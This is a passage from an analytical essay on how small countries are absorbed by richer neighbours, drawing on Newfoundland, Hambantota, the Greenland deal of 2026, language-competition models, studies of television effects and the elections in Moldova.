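Wartime spending on American and Canadian bases brought Newfoundland jobs and budget surpluses. In 1946 voters elected a convention to debate the country's future. It voted 29 to 16 against putting union with Canada on the ballot, but Britain included it anyway. In the first referendum, on June 3, 1948, 44.6% voted for a return to self-government, 41.1% for union with Canada and 14.3% for keeping the British-appointed commission that governed the country. The second, on July 22, dropped the commission option, and union with Canada won by 52.3%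 to 47.7%, or about 7,000 votes. Canada had offered to take over most of Newfoundland's debt and extend its pensions and family allowances. The allowances gave mothers a monthly payment in fishing villages where many families seldom saw cash.

Historians disagree about how freely Newfoundland chose to join Canada in 1948. Greg Malone's *Don't Tell the Newfoundlanders* (2012) describes a conspiracy between Britain and Canada. Peter Neary, in *Newfoundland in the North Atlantic World* (1988), also found that the two governments steered toward union, but he held that the voters made the final decision. Requiring 55% of the vote would have blocked union without settling what to do instead. A high threshold protects the existing arrangement, which in 1948 was government by commission, and hardly anyone wanted that. Newfoundland had already given up its strongest position in 1933, when its 27 elected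 members could still have rejected the suspension of self-government.

### Hambantota and the "debt trap"

Some critics accuse China of lending poor countries more than they can repay in order to seize assets when they default, doing deliberately what Britain did to Newfoundland more or less by accident. The Indian commentator Brahma Chellaney popularized the phrase "debt-trap diplomacy" for this alleged practice in 2017. Sri Lanka had borrowed over $1 billion from a Chinese state bank to build a port at Hambantota, on its southern coast. The port lost money, and later that year a Chinese state-controlled company, China Merchants, paid $1.12 billion for a controlling stake and a 99-year lease.

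Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire disputed almost every step of this account in "The Chinese 'Debt Trap' Is a Myth" (2021), in *The Atlantic*. They found that the port was a Sri Lankan idea, which Canadian and Danish engineering firms had studied before China financed it. The government had not defaulted on the port loans, which accounted for about 5% of its debt payments in 2017. China did not cancel the loans in exchange for the port, so Sri Lanka still owed them after the lease. It used China Merchants' money to build up its dollar reserves, mainly to repay other creditors. Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri reached similar conclusions in a 2020 paper for Chatham House, a British think tank.

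Writers making this rebuttal had put China's share of Sri Lanka's foreign debt at around 10%, a figure that later needed correcting. Umesh Moramudali and Thilina Panduwawala also counted loans to state-owned companies and arrived at about 20% for the end of 2021. That makes China a large creditor, though still well behind the bondholders.

Sri Lanka's sale of Hambantota port was a buyout, although the research refutes the claim that China planned to seize the port. The government was short of dollars and sold control for 99 years to one of only two bidders, both Chinese. With more bidders or larger reserves, it could have held out for better terms. When Sri Lanka defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022, its creditors had to negotiate, and none of them took territory.

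### Greenland, 2025 and 2026

Greenland, with 57,000 people, governs its domestic affairs within the Kingdom of Denmark, which handles foreign and defense policy. People there can own houses but not the ground underneath, which belongs to the public. A buyer therefore can't acquire land household by household and has to deal with Greenlanders collectively.

Danish law also protects Greenlanders from being sold without their consent. In 1917 Denmark sold its Caribbean islands to the United States for $25 million without giving the islanders a binding vote. Under Article 21 of the Greenland Self-Government Act of 2009, the people of Greenland decide whether to become independent. Greenland's parliament, Greenland's voters in a referendum and the Danish parliament must then approve the terms. To join the US, Greenland would first have to leave Denmark this way and then make a second agreement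 with Washington.

President Trump said in January 2025 that Denmark should give up control of Greenland. A year later his officials were discussing lump sums of $10,000 to $100,000 for each Greenlander, according to a Reuters report published by RTÉ, *Trump administration mulls payments to sway Greenlanders to join US*. The payments were meant to persuade Greenlanders to secede and perhaps join the US. Another option was a compact of free association like those the US has with three Pacific island states, where it provides services and its military operates freely. The White House confirmed only that it was looking at what a purchase might involve, and it did not rule out force.

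Even the highest offer, $100,000 per person, was low. It would cost $5.7 billion in total, less than half the lowest estimate of Greenland's value in The New York Sun's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Paying Greenlanders To Secede From Denmark*. That estimate, based on what the US paid for Alaska and the Caribbean islands, was $12.5 billion, or about $220,000 per person. Denmark's annual grant to Greenland is worth roughly $10,000 per person, so the lowest offer would replace it for one year and the highest for about ten.

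An equal payment to everyone after a yes vote also lacks the trick in the household example, because each voter would weigh the whole payment against everything they would lose by joining. The trick would return if only those who voted yes were paid, because a single vote barely affects the result but would earn the voter the full sum. A secret ballot largely prevents payments of that kind.

Most Greenlanders opposed joining the US. In January 2025 Verian's *Opinion poll in Greenland, January 2025* (2025) found 85% against leaving Denmark for the US and 6% in favor, among 497 people. A US firm, Patriot Polling, reported 57.3% in favor of joining that month, but EBU Spotlight's *Opinion poll finds majority of Greenlanders support joining the U.S* questioned the firm's reliability. Ta Nea's *Δημοσκόπηση* (2026) reported that another survey a year later found 76% against and only 8% who thought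 joining would be beneficial. The questions differed, so the drop in opposition may mean little. Most of those who objected worried about losing Danish-style healthcare, education and care for the elderly.

Greenland is more vulnerable on the question of independence. In the Verian poll, 56% would have voted for it, but 45% didn't want it if it lowered their standard of living. A rich neighbor could try to overcome that objection with money. In the March 2025 election, Naleraq, the party most eager for quick independence and for talks with Washington, won about a quarter of the vote. The more cautious Demokraatit came first with about 30%, and the other parties formed a government without Naleraq. When Trump renewed his pressure in January 2026, Prime Minister Jens-Frederik Nielsen said that if Greenland had to choose between the United States and Denmark at that moment, it would choose Denmark,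 according to Mediafax's *Sondaj Reuters* (2026).

Later that month Trump withdrew his threat of force and announced the outline of a deal. The US, Denmark and Greenland signed a defense agreement on September 22, 2026. It reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty and Greenland's right to self-determination, and allows the US to expand its existing base at Pituffik and open new ones at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* also lets the US propose further bases. Disputes go to ministers after 90 days, but the article on bases has no provision for what happens if the ministers disagree.

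Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on November 3 by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to Anews' *Greenland parliament approves defense deal expanding US military presence* (2026). The Danish parliament then approved it by 109 votes to none, according to RMF24's *Duński parlament zdecydował w sprawie Grenlandii. Chodzi o umowę z USA*. A week later Trump told reporters "we got Greenland", which Danish officials denied.

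The Danes are right about sovereignty, and the US already had wide access under a 1951 agreement. It once had about 50 bases on the island, according to Fortune (2026). But the new agreement is irreversible in the sense that it outlasts the threats that produced it. It has no end date, and any change needs the consent of all three parties, according to The Korea Times' *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?* (2026). If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over Denmark's obligations under the deal. Greenlanders can still vote to leave Denmark, but leaving would no longer free them from the American bases.

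It is also unclear what Greenland was paid. Construction and service contracts for the bases should go to Greenlandic firms as far as possible, but Trump boasted that the deal came at no cost to the US. All the abstentions came from Naleraq, until then seen as the most pro-American party. RMF24's *Parlament Grenlandii zatwierdził umowę z USA ws. bezpieczeństwa w Arktyce* reports that its leader, Pele Broberg, claimed the government had dropped a demand for financial compensation. Greenland was not militarily secure against the US, so its consent is weak evidence of what a secure country would have accepted. Its refusal to join the US is better evidence, because it held out against both money and threats.

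The agreement also restricts who else may buy into Greenland. Investors from outside NATO, its partner countries and the EU may not gain control or significant influence in sensitive sectors such as mining, unless the three governments agree that there is no danger. Greenland is to screen investments in close consultation with Danish and US authorities. It has no screening law yet, and its government withdrew a screening bill in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Greenland Deal*.

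It is unclear how much such a law would stop. EU governments blocked only about 1% of the foreign investments they formally examined in 2022, though screening may also discourage buyers who expect a refusal. Greenland's most visible success came from a rival offer in 2018, when Denmark offered to help finance new airports after a Chinese state-owned builder had made the shortlist. The Chinese company later withdrew. Trump's interest has had a similar effect. In September 2025 Denmark pledged another 1.6 billion crowns ($253 million) for healthcare and infrastructure through 2029, according to Reuters' *Denmark pledges $253 million for Greenland's infrastructure, healthcare* (2025), and a year later the EU announced a €200 million package. Greenland gets better terms when several rich partners compete for it, and the new investment rules reduce the number of partners that can.

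## Being culturally absorbed through trade, media, language and marriage

R can refuse every offer for its land and still be absorbed if its people take up E's language, tastes and loyalties with no one directing the change. Absorption differs from conquest because nobody is forced to change. A government that beats children for speaking their parents' language at school is using force, even if the result is the same. Absorption also differs from deliberate persuasion, in which someone sets out to change R, for instance by broadcasting political programs across the border. A film studio in E that wants to sell tickets in R may unintentionally change R more than the broadcasts do.

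Language, tastes and loyalties don't always change together. By 1911 fewer than a fifth of the people of Ireland could speak Irish, yet most of the island left the United Kingdom in 1922. Loyalty is hard to measure, but censuses have long recorded what languages people speak, so the simplest formal models of absorption are about language.

### How one language replaces another

In *Modelling the dynamics of language death* (2003), the mathematicians Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz imagine a population in which everyone speaks one of two languages. Let x be the fraction who speak R's language and 1 − x the fraction who speak E's. R's language has a status s between 0 and 1, which stands for the social and economic opportunities it offers, and E's has status 1 − s. In each period a fraction c·s·x^a of E's speakers switch to R's language, and a fraction c·(1 − s)·(1 − x)^a of R's speakers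 switch to E's. The constant c sets the pace, and a determines how strongly people follow the crowd. The fraction speaking R's language then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·s·x^a − x·c·(1 − s)·(1 − x)^a

The first term is the number of people R's language gains, and the second is the number it loses. Abrams and Strogatz fitted this equation to the numbers of speakers in 42 regions, including parts of Peru, Wales, Scotland and Ireland. They found that a averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. When a is above 1, a language that doubles its speakers more than doubles its power to attract new ones, so any lead grows until one of the two languages dies out.

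Which language dies depends on both how many people speak it and its status. Gains and losses balance when x/(1 − x) equals ((1 − s)/s)^(1/(a − 1)), and R's language survives only if its share of speakers starts above that point. If a is 1.31 and s is 0.4, the balance is at 79%, so a language spoken by three quarters of the population would die out because of a fairly small disadvantage in status. The balance drops to 67% if a is one standard deviation higher, but a language spoken by a large majority could still die out.

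This gives people in R a reason to mind being outgrown. As E gets richer, jobs that require E's language pay better, so the status of R's language falls even if wages in R are rising. The number of people who speak R's language can then fall, even though R's output has fallen only relative to E's.

In the model, everyone meets everyone else, which isn't true of two countries with a border between them, and nobody speaks both languages. Abrams and Strogatz knew that bilingual societies exist, but thought most of them consisted of formerly separate groups that had only recently begun to mix. They also found that both languages can survive if a government raises the status of the weaker one as it declines, and cited Quebec's support for French as a policy that slowed a decline. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) discusses extended models in which a language with lower status overall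 survives beside a stronger one without such help.

Mira and Paredes, in *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, added bilinguals. They were interested in Galicia, in northwestern Spain, where most people spoke both Galician and Spanish. Someone who takes up a second language can either keep the first one or drop it. Mira and Paredes assumed that a fraction k keep it, and that k is higher when the languages are more alike, since a Galician can learn Spanish more easily than a speaker of Quechua can. If y is the fraction who speak only E's language, the fraction who speak only R's changes at the rate

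dx/dt = c·[(1 − x)(1 − k)·s·(1 − y)^a − x(1 − s)(1 − x)^a]

and the equation for y is the same with the roles reversed. If k is below a certain threshold, the lower-status language dies out as before. Above it, a bilingual group survives alongside people who speak only one language. According to *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete* (2010), this is also more likely when the two languages are close in status.

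For Galicia the best fit had k at 0.80, a at 1.50 and the status of Galician at 0.26. With these values, Galician is below the threshold, and the equations predict that only Spanish will survive in the long run. Galician's status would have to rise to about 0.34 for both languages to last. It may have done so after the period Mira and Paredes studied. They used only data from before 1978, when Galician began to gain political support, and it later became an official language in the region.

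### Parents who resist

The language models treat people as choosing for themselves. But children get most of their first language, religion and manners from their parents, who often care a great deal about the result. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, put parents at the center. Suppose a fraction q of the people in a mixed population have R's culture and the rest have E's. A parent from R succeeds in passing on R's culture directly with probability dR, and a parent from E passes on E's with probability dE. A child whose parent fails copies an adult picked at random. Since children who copy at random don't change the balance on average, the fraction with R's culture changes at the rate

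dq/dt = q(1 − q)(dR − dE)

If dR and dE never changed, the culture with the more successful parents would eventually take over completely. But Bisin and Verdier argue that parents adjust their efforts, and that those in the majority can do less than those in the minority because a child who copies a stranger will probably pick up the majority culture.

In the simplest version, dR equals (1 − q)·VR, where VR measures how much R's parents would mind if their child took up E's culture. Likewise dE equals q·VE. Suppose R's people are a tenth of the population and both sides mind equally, with V at 0.5. R's parents then succeed directly 45% of the time and E's only 5% of the time. In one generation R's share rises from 10% to 13.6%. It stops rising when the two efforts are equal, at

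q* = VR / (VR + VE)

which here is a half. If R's parents minded twice as much as E's, R's culture would end up with two thirds. The starting share has no effect on the result as long as both groups exist at the beginning.

This is nearly the opposite of what happens in Abrams and Strogatz's language model. Both equations can be written as x(1 − x) times a difference, but in theirs the difference favors the more common language, and here it favors the rarer culture. Whether R's way of life survives among E's people thus depends on whether being outnumbered makes it less attractive to newcomers or makes R's parents work harder to pass it on. Probably both happen. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier point to the resilience of ethnic and religious traits over generations, which fits the cultural model, while the decline of Welsh and Quechua fits the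 language model.

The second equation overstates how well small groups keep their culture, because it treats VR as fixed when a rich neighbor can lower it. Parents in R who think their daughter will earn twice as much if she grows up speaking E's language may still love their own language, but they will put less effort into teaching it. If VR falls to 0.05 while VE is 0.45, R's share settles at 10%. If VR falls to zero, R's culture disappears. The equation also assumes that small groups can work harder than large ones to pass on their culture. But some things are harder to pass on in a small group, such as a language that needs enough pupils to fill a school. Bisin and Verdier (2023) note in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* that if parents put in more effort as their culture becomes more common, the population moves toward uniformity.

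The outcome also depends on the kind of trait being passed on. A child usually belongs to one religion, but tastes in food or music can blend. In models where each child's traits fall somewhere between the parent's and the society's average, the whole population converges on one mixture, even when parents choose how hard they try to pass on their own traits.

Marriage affects absorption in a similar way. If R's people make up a tenth of a population and choose partners at random, nine in ten of them marry someone from E, while only one in ten of E's people marry someone from R. Parents who share a culture pass it on more easily, so marrying within the group helps a minority to last. R's border makes such marriages more likely, since most people marry someone who lives near them.

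### Soap operas in Brazil

The models show how absorption could happen but not how much a neighbor's films or products change people. Some of the best evidence on television comes from Brazil, where the network Rede Globo reached 4 of the country's 3,659 local areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. Its most popular programs were its own soap operas, or novelas. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, looked at 115 of these and found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman could expect to have nearly six children.

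La Ferrara and colleagues compared births in each area before and after Globo's signal arrived, using areas without the signal to estimate what would have happened anyway. They allowed for lasting differences between areas and for changes in wealth, education and the number of doctors. Births didn't begin to fall until after Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network was choosing places where families were already shrinking. According to the published version of their article, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points. This is about 5% of the average chance, or the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling.

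Globo could account for about 7% of the overall fall in Brazilian fertility. If that applies to the fall from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, television lowered fertility by about a fifth of a child per woman. The novelas had a more visible effect on names. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it.

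Nobody seems to have planned the smaller families. The military government helped Globo grow because it wanted to integrate the country, and it was more interested in filling remote regions with people than in family planning. Some novela writers opposed the government and slipped ideas such as women's independence into their plots. But the families on screen were small partly because a novela follows four or five of them, and the audience would lose track if each had six children.

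The novelas were Brazilian, however, so they spread the way of life of the middle class in Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, not a foreign one. Another network, SBT, relied on programs from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians generally didn't find realistic, and its arrival had no significant effect on births. This is mildly reassuring for R, because it suggests that people imitate characters they see as similar to themselves. But SBT only began in 1981, when many viewers had already been watching Globo for years, so the comparison isn't a clean test of foreign against domestic television.

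### Cable television in India

Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied a faster change in *The Power of TV* (2009), using annual surveys of people in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages in those years, bringing popular serials about city families. Women in those villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more likely to take part in household decisions. They also had fewer children. Some of these effects were as large as the effect of about five years of schooling.

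Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the same data and reproduced most of the results, but have less confidence in them. Cable television had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 53.8% of the sample. But in Brazil, television had the most effect on poorer and less educated women.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found a mistake in the measure of attitudes to beating, which combined answers about six situations. Jensen and Oster had described one as a case where the wife's family failed to provide the expected jewelry or money, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu approved of beating in that case, compared with 3.1% in a national survey that asked about the missing jewelry or money. This question contributed the most to the result. Without it, the effect of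 cable on attitudes to beating was smaller and only marginally significant. When they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, there was no effect. They also doubt that a survey with so few newly connected villages can distinguish small effects from chance.

### Trade and the convergence of values

Trade in goods may also change a society's culture. In *Product-Based Cultural Change* (2014), the economists Nicolas Maystre, Jacques Olivier, Mathias Thoenig and Thierry Verdier propose that companies make what suits the most common tastes, while consumers' tastes adapt to what is on sale. If trade let the same companies serve R and E, the two populations would therefore grow more alike. The economists tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion, family and trust. They found that between 1989 and 2004, the answers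 of pairs of countries that traded more became more alike. The effect was stronger for products that differ by brand or design, such as clothes, than for interchangeable ones such as wheat.

Countries may also trade more because they have become more alike. Maystre and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of trade statistically, but that is much harder than it was in Brazil, where the timing of the signal had little to do with births. When the cultural distance between two countries shrinks, their measure also can't show which one changed. Economists disagree about whether, in theory, trade in goods brings cultures together. *Globalization and the Dynamics of Cultural Identity* (2008), by three of the same four economists, presents a model in which trade in goods makes cultures diverge and only social contact makes them converge.

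Most of this evidence concerns family size or fairly superficial things like names and tastes. A woman who has two children instead of three may be following a television heroine without having changed her religion or her idea of right and wrong. Attitudes to wife-beating are closer to a basic value, but the Indian result is weakest there. The World Values Survey covers religion and morality, but only as national averages. None of the studies followed people long enough to show whether their loyalties changed, and none looked at a rich country absorbing a small neighbour.

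### The Manchus

The Manchus are the best-known case of a people with overwhelming military power who lost their language. They came from the northeast of what is now China, took Beijing in 1644, and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until 1912. They probably numbered a few hundred thousand, among well over 100 million Chinese.

The Manchus, who ruled China under the Qing dynasty, tried hard to stay separate from the Chinese. Manchu men belonged to the Eight Banners, a hereditary army that also included Mongols and some Chinese. Banner families lived in their own quarters in garrison cities and received government pay. For most of the dynasty they weren't supposed to work as merchants or marry Chinese people from outside the banners. But by the middle of the eighteenth century the Qianlong emperor was complaining that his bannermen spoke poor Manchu, and by the late nineteenth most of those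 in Chinese cities spoke only Chinese. About 10 million people in China are registered as Manchu today, but only a handful of old people grew up speaking the language.

The Xibe, a related people who also served in the banners, had a different fate. In 1764 the court sent several thousand Xibe soldiers and family members to guard the Ili valley, on the far western frontier, where few of their neighbors spoke Chinese. Thousands of their descendants still speak a language very close to Manchu.

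Historians agree that the Manchu language declined but disagree about what that meant. In 1967 Ping-ti Ho argued that the Qing succeeded because the Manchus adopted Chinese institutions and Confucian thought. Evelyn Rawski argued instead, in *Reenvisioning the Qing* (1996), that they succeeded because they kept their ties to Mongols and other peoples outside China proper and ruled each part of the empire differently. Ho answered in *In Defense of Sinicization* (1998) that the Manchus could keep those ties while adopting Chinese ways, and that they couldn't have governed hundreds of millions of Chinese without becoming largely Chinese themselves. Rawski's side, which drew on documents in Manchu, became known as the New Qing History.

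Mark Elliott, one of its leading figures, argues in *The Manchu Way* (2001) that bannermen remained a distinct people long after they stopped speaking Manchu, because they kept their own legal status, quarters and pay. Their neighbors still saw them as different during the 1911 revolution, when rebels in the city of Xi'an stormed the Manchu quarter and killed thousands of people. Ho's view fits the language and how the state worked, while Elliott's fits the question of who counted as a Manchu. That question remained unsettled after the banners ended. Between the censuses of 1982 and 1990, the number of registered Manchus rose from 4.3 million to 9.8 million, far more than births could explain. Many families who had passed as Chinese registered again once it was safe, and minorities had some advantages in schooling and family planning.

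The number of speakers seems to have mattered more than wealth. Bannermen began with secure pay and better prospects than most of the Chinese around them, but they still adopted Chinese. In the Abrams and Strogatz model, a language spoken by one person in 300 needs a status of about 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1, to survive. Manchu was the language of the court and of many state papers, but Chinese was the language of the markets, the theaters and nearly all the books. The ban on intermarriage, which lasted until 1902, may have helped keep the Manchus a separate people, but it didn't save their language.

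Military power let the Manchus move into a much larger society, which exposed them to absorption. R's people stay at home, where they are the majority, so their language starts from a much stronger position than Manchu did. E, the other imaginary country, would repeat the Manchus' mistake if it sent its people to settle in a more populous place.

The Manchus had also kept their homeland largely closed to Chinese settlers for about two centuries. Around 1860 Russia took a large part of it, and the court began to open the rest, hoping Chinese farmers would help hold the land. Within a few decades Chinese settlers greatly outnumbered the Manchus there too.

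## Deliberate persuasion of a whole country from outside

E's government can broadcast across the border, buy advertisements or run fake accounts to get R's citizens to want what E wants, rather than wait for films and marriages to change R. The effect is hard to measure because people choose what they watch, and viewers of E's news who like E may have liked it already. The best studies therefore look at places where hills and distance determined who could get a signal.

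### West German television in East Germany

West German television reached most of East Germany but not the district around Dresden, in the far southeast. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) compared Dresden with seven other districts, using a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults. A state institute for youth research ran the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, but the data stayed secret until after reunification. In the Dresden district, 64% never watched West German television. In the other districts, 65% watched it every day and only 2% never did. Dresden was otherwise much like the rest of the country. It had voted like the other districts in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans moved across a county line only about once in 64 years on average, so few could have moved to get a better signal.

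The two political scientists compared attitudes in Dresden with those in the other districts. They then scaled the difference up, because location determined whether people watched West German television for only about 62% of the respondents. They found that West German television made young East Germans more supportive of their communist government. On questions such as whether they felt closely attached to East Germany, it raised their answers by 0.19 to 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 4, or roughly 6 to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

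The most likely reason is that East Germans watched Western television for fun. Access to it made them clearly more satisfied with what they could do in their free time. Those with access also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because the news showed unemployment and crime, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Kern and Hainmueller also looked at applications to emigrate, which could get the applicant fired. Within the Dresden district, counties without West German television had 6 applications a year per 1,000 residents, and counties with at least some reception had 2.8. The pattern was less clear across the whole country. Dresden had the highest rate in 1988, at 16.4, but East Berlin, where nearly everyone could watch West German television, came second with 11.8.

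East German officials eventually noticed the same thing. In the 1960s communist youth squads tore down antennas that pointed west. In the 1980s the residents of Weissenberg, a town in the Dresden district, put up an illegal satellite dish, and local officials reported that everyone there who had applied to emigrate had withdrawn their application. Those officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had a motive to exaggerate. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, allowed private satellite dishes almost without restriction.

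The result shows that a richer neighbor's broadcasters can win nearly the whole audience and still leave people more content with their own government. This doesn't mean a campaign designed to convert East Germans would have failed, because West German broadcasters were making programs mainly for West Germans, although some of their political magazines covered the East.

### Russian television in Ukraine

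Russian television in 2014 had a much plainer political purpose. Analog signals from Russia reached northeastern Ukraine, where the terrain gave some settlements good reception and their neighbors none. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) used this difference in reception to study Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held after Russia had annexed Crimea. It combined precinct results with a voter survey.

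Peisakhin and Rozenas found that pro-Russian candidates and parties did substantially better where people could receive Russian television. The survey suggests that the broadcasts changed people's views and didn't just get existing supporters to vote. Viewers who had previously backed pro-Russian candidates moved further toward Russia, while those who had been hostile to Russia either didn't move or moved away from it.

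The average effect on a country therefore depends on its mix of sympathizers and opponents. Suppose a broadcast moves sympathizers 5 points toward E and opponents 2 points away. If 60% of people are sympathizers and the rest are opponents, E gains 2.2 points on average. If only 10% are sympathizers, E loses 1.3 points. The region that Peisakhin and Rozenas studied had long voted for pro-Russian candidates, so the same broadcasts might not have helped Russia in western Ukraine, and might even have reduced its support there.

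Television also seems to have worked better than social media. Maschmeyer, Abrahams and colleagues (2025), in *Donetsk don't tell*, surveyed 903 Ukrainians before the full-scale invasion of 2022 about fifteen false or misleading stories that Russia was promoting. People who watched partisan television channels were more likely to have heard these stories and to believe them. People who followed partisan social media channels were not, except on YouTube. This is only a correlation, since people who already believed the stories may have chosen those channels. But it is plausible that television was more persuasive, because a station already has an audience that trusts it, while a new social media account has to compete for every follower.

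Ukraine was not militarily secure, and the war makes it impossible to say how much broadcasting alone would have changed Ukrainian opinion over twenty years. Russia's army probably did more than any broadcaster to change it. Support for joining NATO was below 20% in most polls before 2014 and above 80% by late 2022.

### Election campaigns and Russian tweets

People in rich democracies get political messages all the time, and one more seldom changes their vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In such experiments, a real campaign contacts randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and researchers compare their choices with those of voters it left alone. Contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage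 points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted, and the margin of error included zero.

Some campaigns did better. Contact many months before an election moved voters by about 2 points when researchers surveyed them right away, but the effect had disappeared in the few experiments that surveyed them again later. On ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points. Careful targeting also helped. One canvassing organization ran experiments early in 2016 to find out which kinds of voters it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than its usual targeting would have.

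A foreign government usually has fewer means of persuasion than a domestic campaign. Before the 2016 American election, the Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimated that posts from these accounts could have reached 32 million Americans. But 1% of users received 70% of the posts, and strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway, received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and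 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful connection between exposure to the Russian posts on Twitter and changes in users' opinions or votes. Their best estimate was that exposure was associated with a 0.18-point drop in Trump's vote, with a range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. That range includes a gain as large as Trump's margin in Michigan, his narrowest win, which was about 0.2 points. The researchers did not assign the posts at random, so they don't claim to have measured cause and effect. They also did not study Facebook or the stolen emails that Russia was accused of releasing during the campaign.

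These results are consistent with the Ukrainian one if persuasion depends on how much of a person's news comes from E. A voter in Ohio who sees four Russian tweets among hundreds of other posts gets a much smaller share of their news from Russia than a family in a Ukrainian border village whose evening news comes from Moscow. No campaign experiment has tested the effect of getting the evening news from Moscow for years.

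### East Germany in 1989 and 1990

East Germany is the hardest case to explain if foreign persuasion achieves little. No foreign army attacked it, yet its government fell within a year of the surveys in Dresden, and the country became part of West Germany, its richer neighbor, on October 3, 1990.

The evidence is against the idea that West German television helped the protests once they began by showing East Germans that others were marching and getting away with it. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern, one of the two political scientists behind the Dresden study, compared areas with and without reception and concluded that the broadcasts had not helped. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later found no sign that West German television had played an important part in mobilizing the protests. Dresden itself was among the first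 cities to see large clashes, in early October 1989, when crowds tried to board trains carrying refugees to the West.

But these studies isolate the effect of television. They can't show the effect of knowing about West German life, because all East Germans knew that West Germans were much richer. People in Dresden had relatives in the West who sent them parcels, and they could see from the goods what a West German wage would buy.

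That knowledge was decades old by 1989, so it can't explain the timing. What had changed was that East Germans could leave and the Soviet Union would no longer help to stop them. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and about 340,000 people left for West Germany over the whole year. Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, but in 1989 the several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers still in the country stayed in their barracks. East Germany's government had been secure against its own citizens only with Soviet help, and it did not survive two months of mass protest without it.

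West German wealth mattered most after the Berlin Wall opened on November 9. At first many protesters wanted a better East Germany. Surveys by the Leipzig institute that had also collected the Dresden data found that support for unification rose from 48% in late November to 79% in early February. West German politicians campaigned openly in the East. Chancellor Helmut Kohl proposed a currency union in February and, days before the election of March 18, 1990, promised small savers one West German mark for each East German mark, which was worth a small fraction of that on the black market. The alliance Kohl supported won 48% of the vote. Bündnis 90, which brought together several of the groups that had led the protests, won 2.9%.

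Persuasion contributed, since Kohl's speeches helped to make unification look near and safe. But he was also offering something real, and E's broadcasters couldn't have made the same offer while the border was closed. The loss of Soviet backing made the collapse possible, the open border set off the rush, and the wealth on offer mostly decided what came next. A militarily secure R that lets its citizens leave freely would also face an open border and the offer of wealth, but it would not have a government that most people wanted to be rid of.

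### Moldova's votes in 2024 and 2025

The European Union wants Moldova, a country of about 2.4 million people between Romania and Ukraine, to become a member, and Russia wants to keep it out. Russia has some 1,500 soldiers in Transnistria, a breakaway region on Moldova's eastern edge, but it didn't use them to decide either vote.

On October 20, 2024, Moldovans voted on whether to write the goal of joining the EU into their constitution. Polls had put Yes well ahead, but in the final count it won by only 749,719 votes to 739,155, or 50.35%, and would have lost without heavy support from Moldovans living abroad. Moldova's police said that a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Russia, had sent about $39 million to more than 130,000 people in September and October. That averages a little under $300 each, more than a typical monthly pension. Election observers from the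 Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) found the vote well run but reported illicit foreign interference and active disinformation.

Nobody measured how many of the people who took the money voted as the network asked. If one in four voted No only because of the money, then without it Yes would have won 52.5% if they had all voted Yes instead, or 51.5% if they had stayed at home. Either way, the payments would have moved the result by one to two points, far more than an average campaign contact does. But much of this was vote-buying rather than persuasion, since someone who votes No for $300 may well still want to join the EU.

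Ten days before the referendum, the EU announced €1.8 billion in support for Moldova, mostly loans, or about €750 per resident. The EU was openly offering to pay for roads and power lines while another foreign power secretly paid voters, so the nearly even vote can't show what one-sided persuasion does.

In Moldova's parliamentary election of September 28, 2025, the governing pro-EU Party of Action and Solidarity won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of 101 seats, compared with 52.8% and 63 seats in 2021. The state had prepared much more thoroughly. Police fined people who had sold their votes, and six days before the election they made 250 searches and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan to start riots. The election commission excluded two parties in the final days, and OSCE observers criticized how little time that left them to appeal. The authorities opened 301 polling stations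 abroad but only two in Russia, where many Moldovans live.

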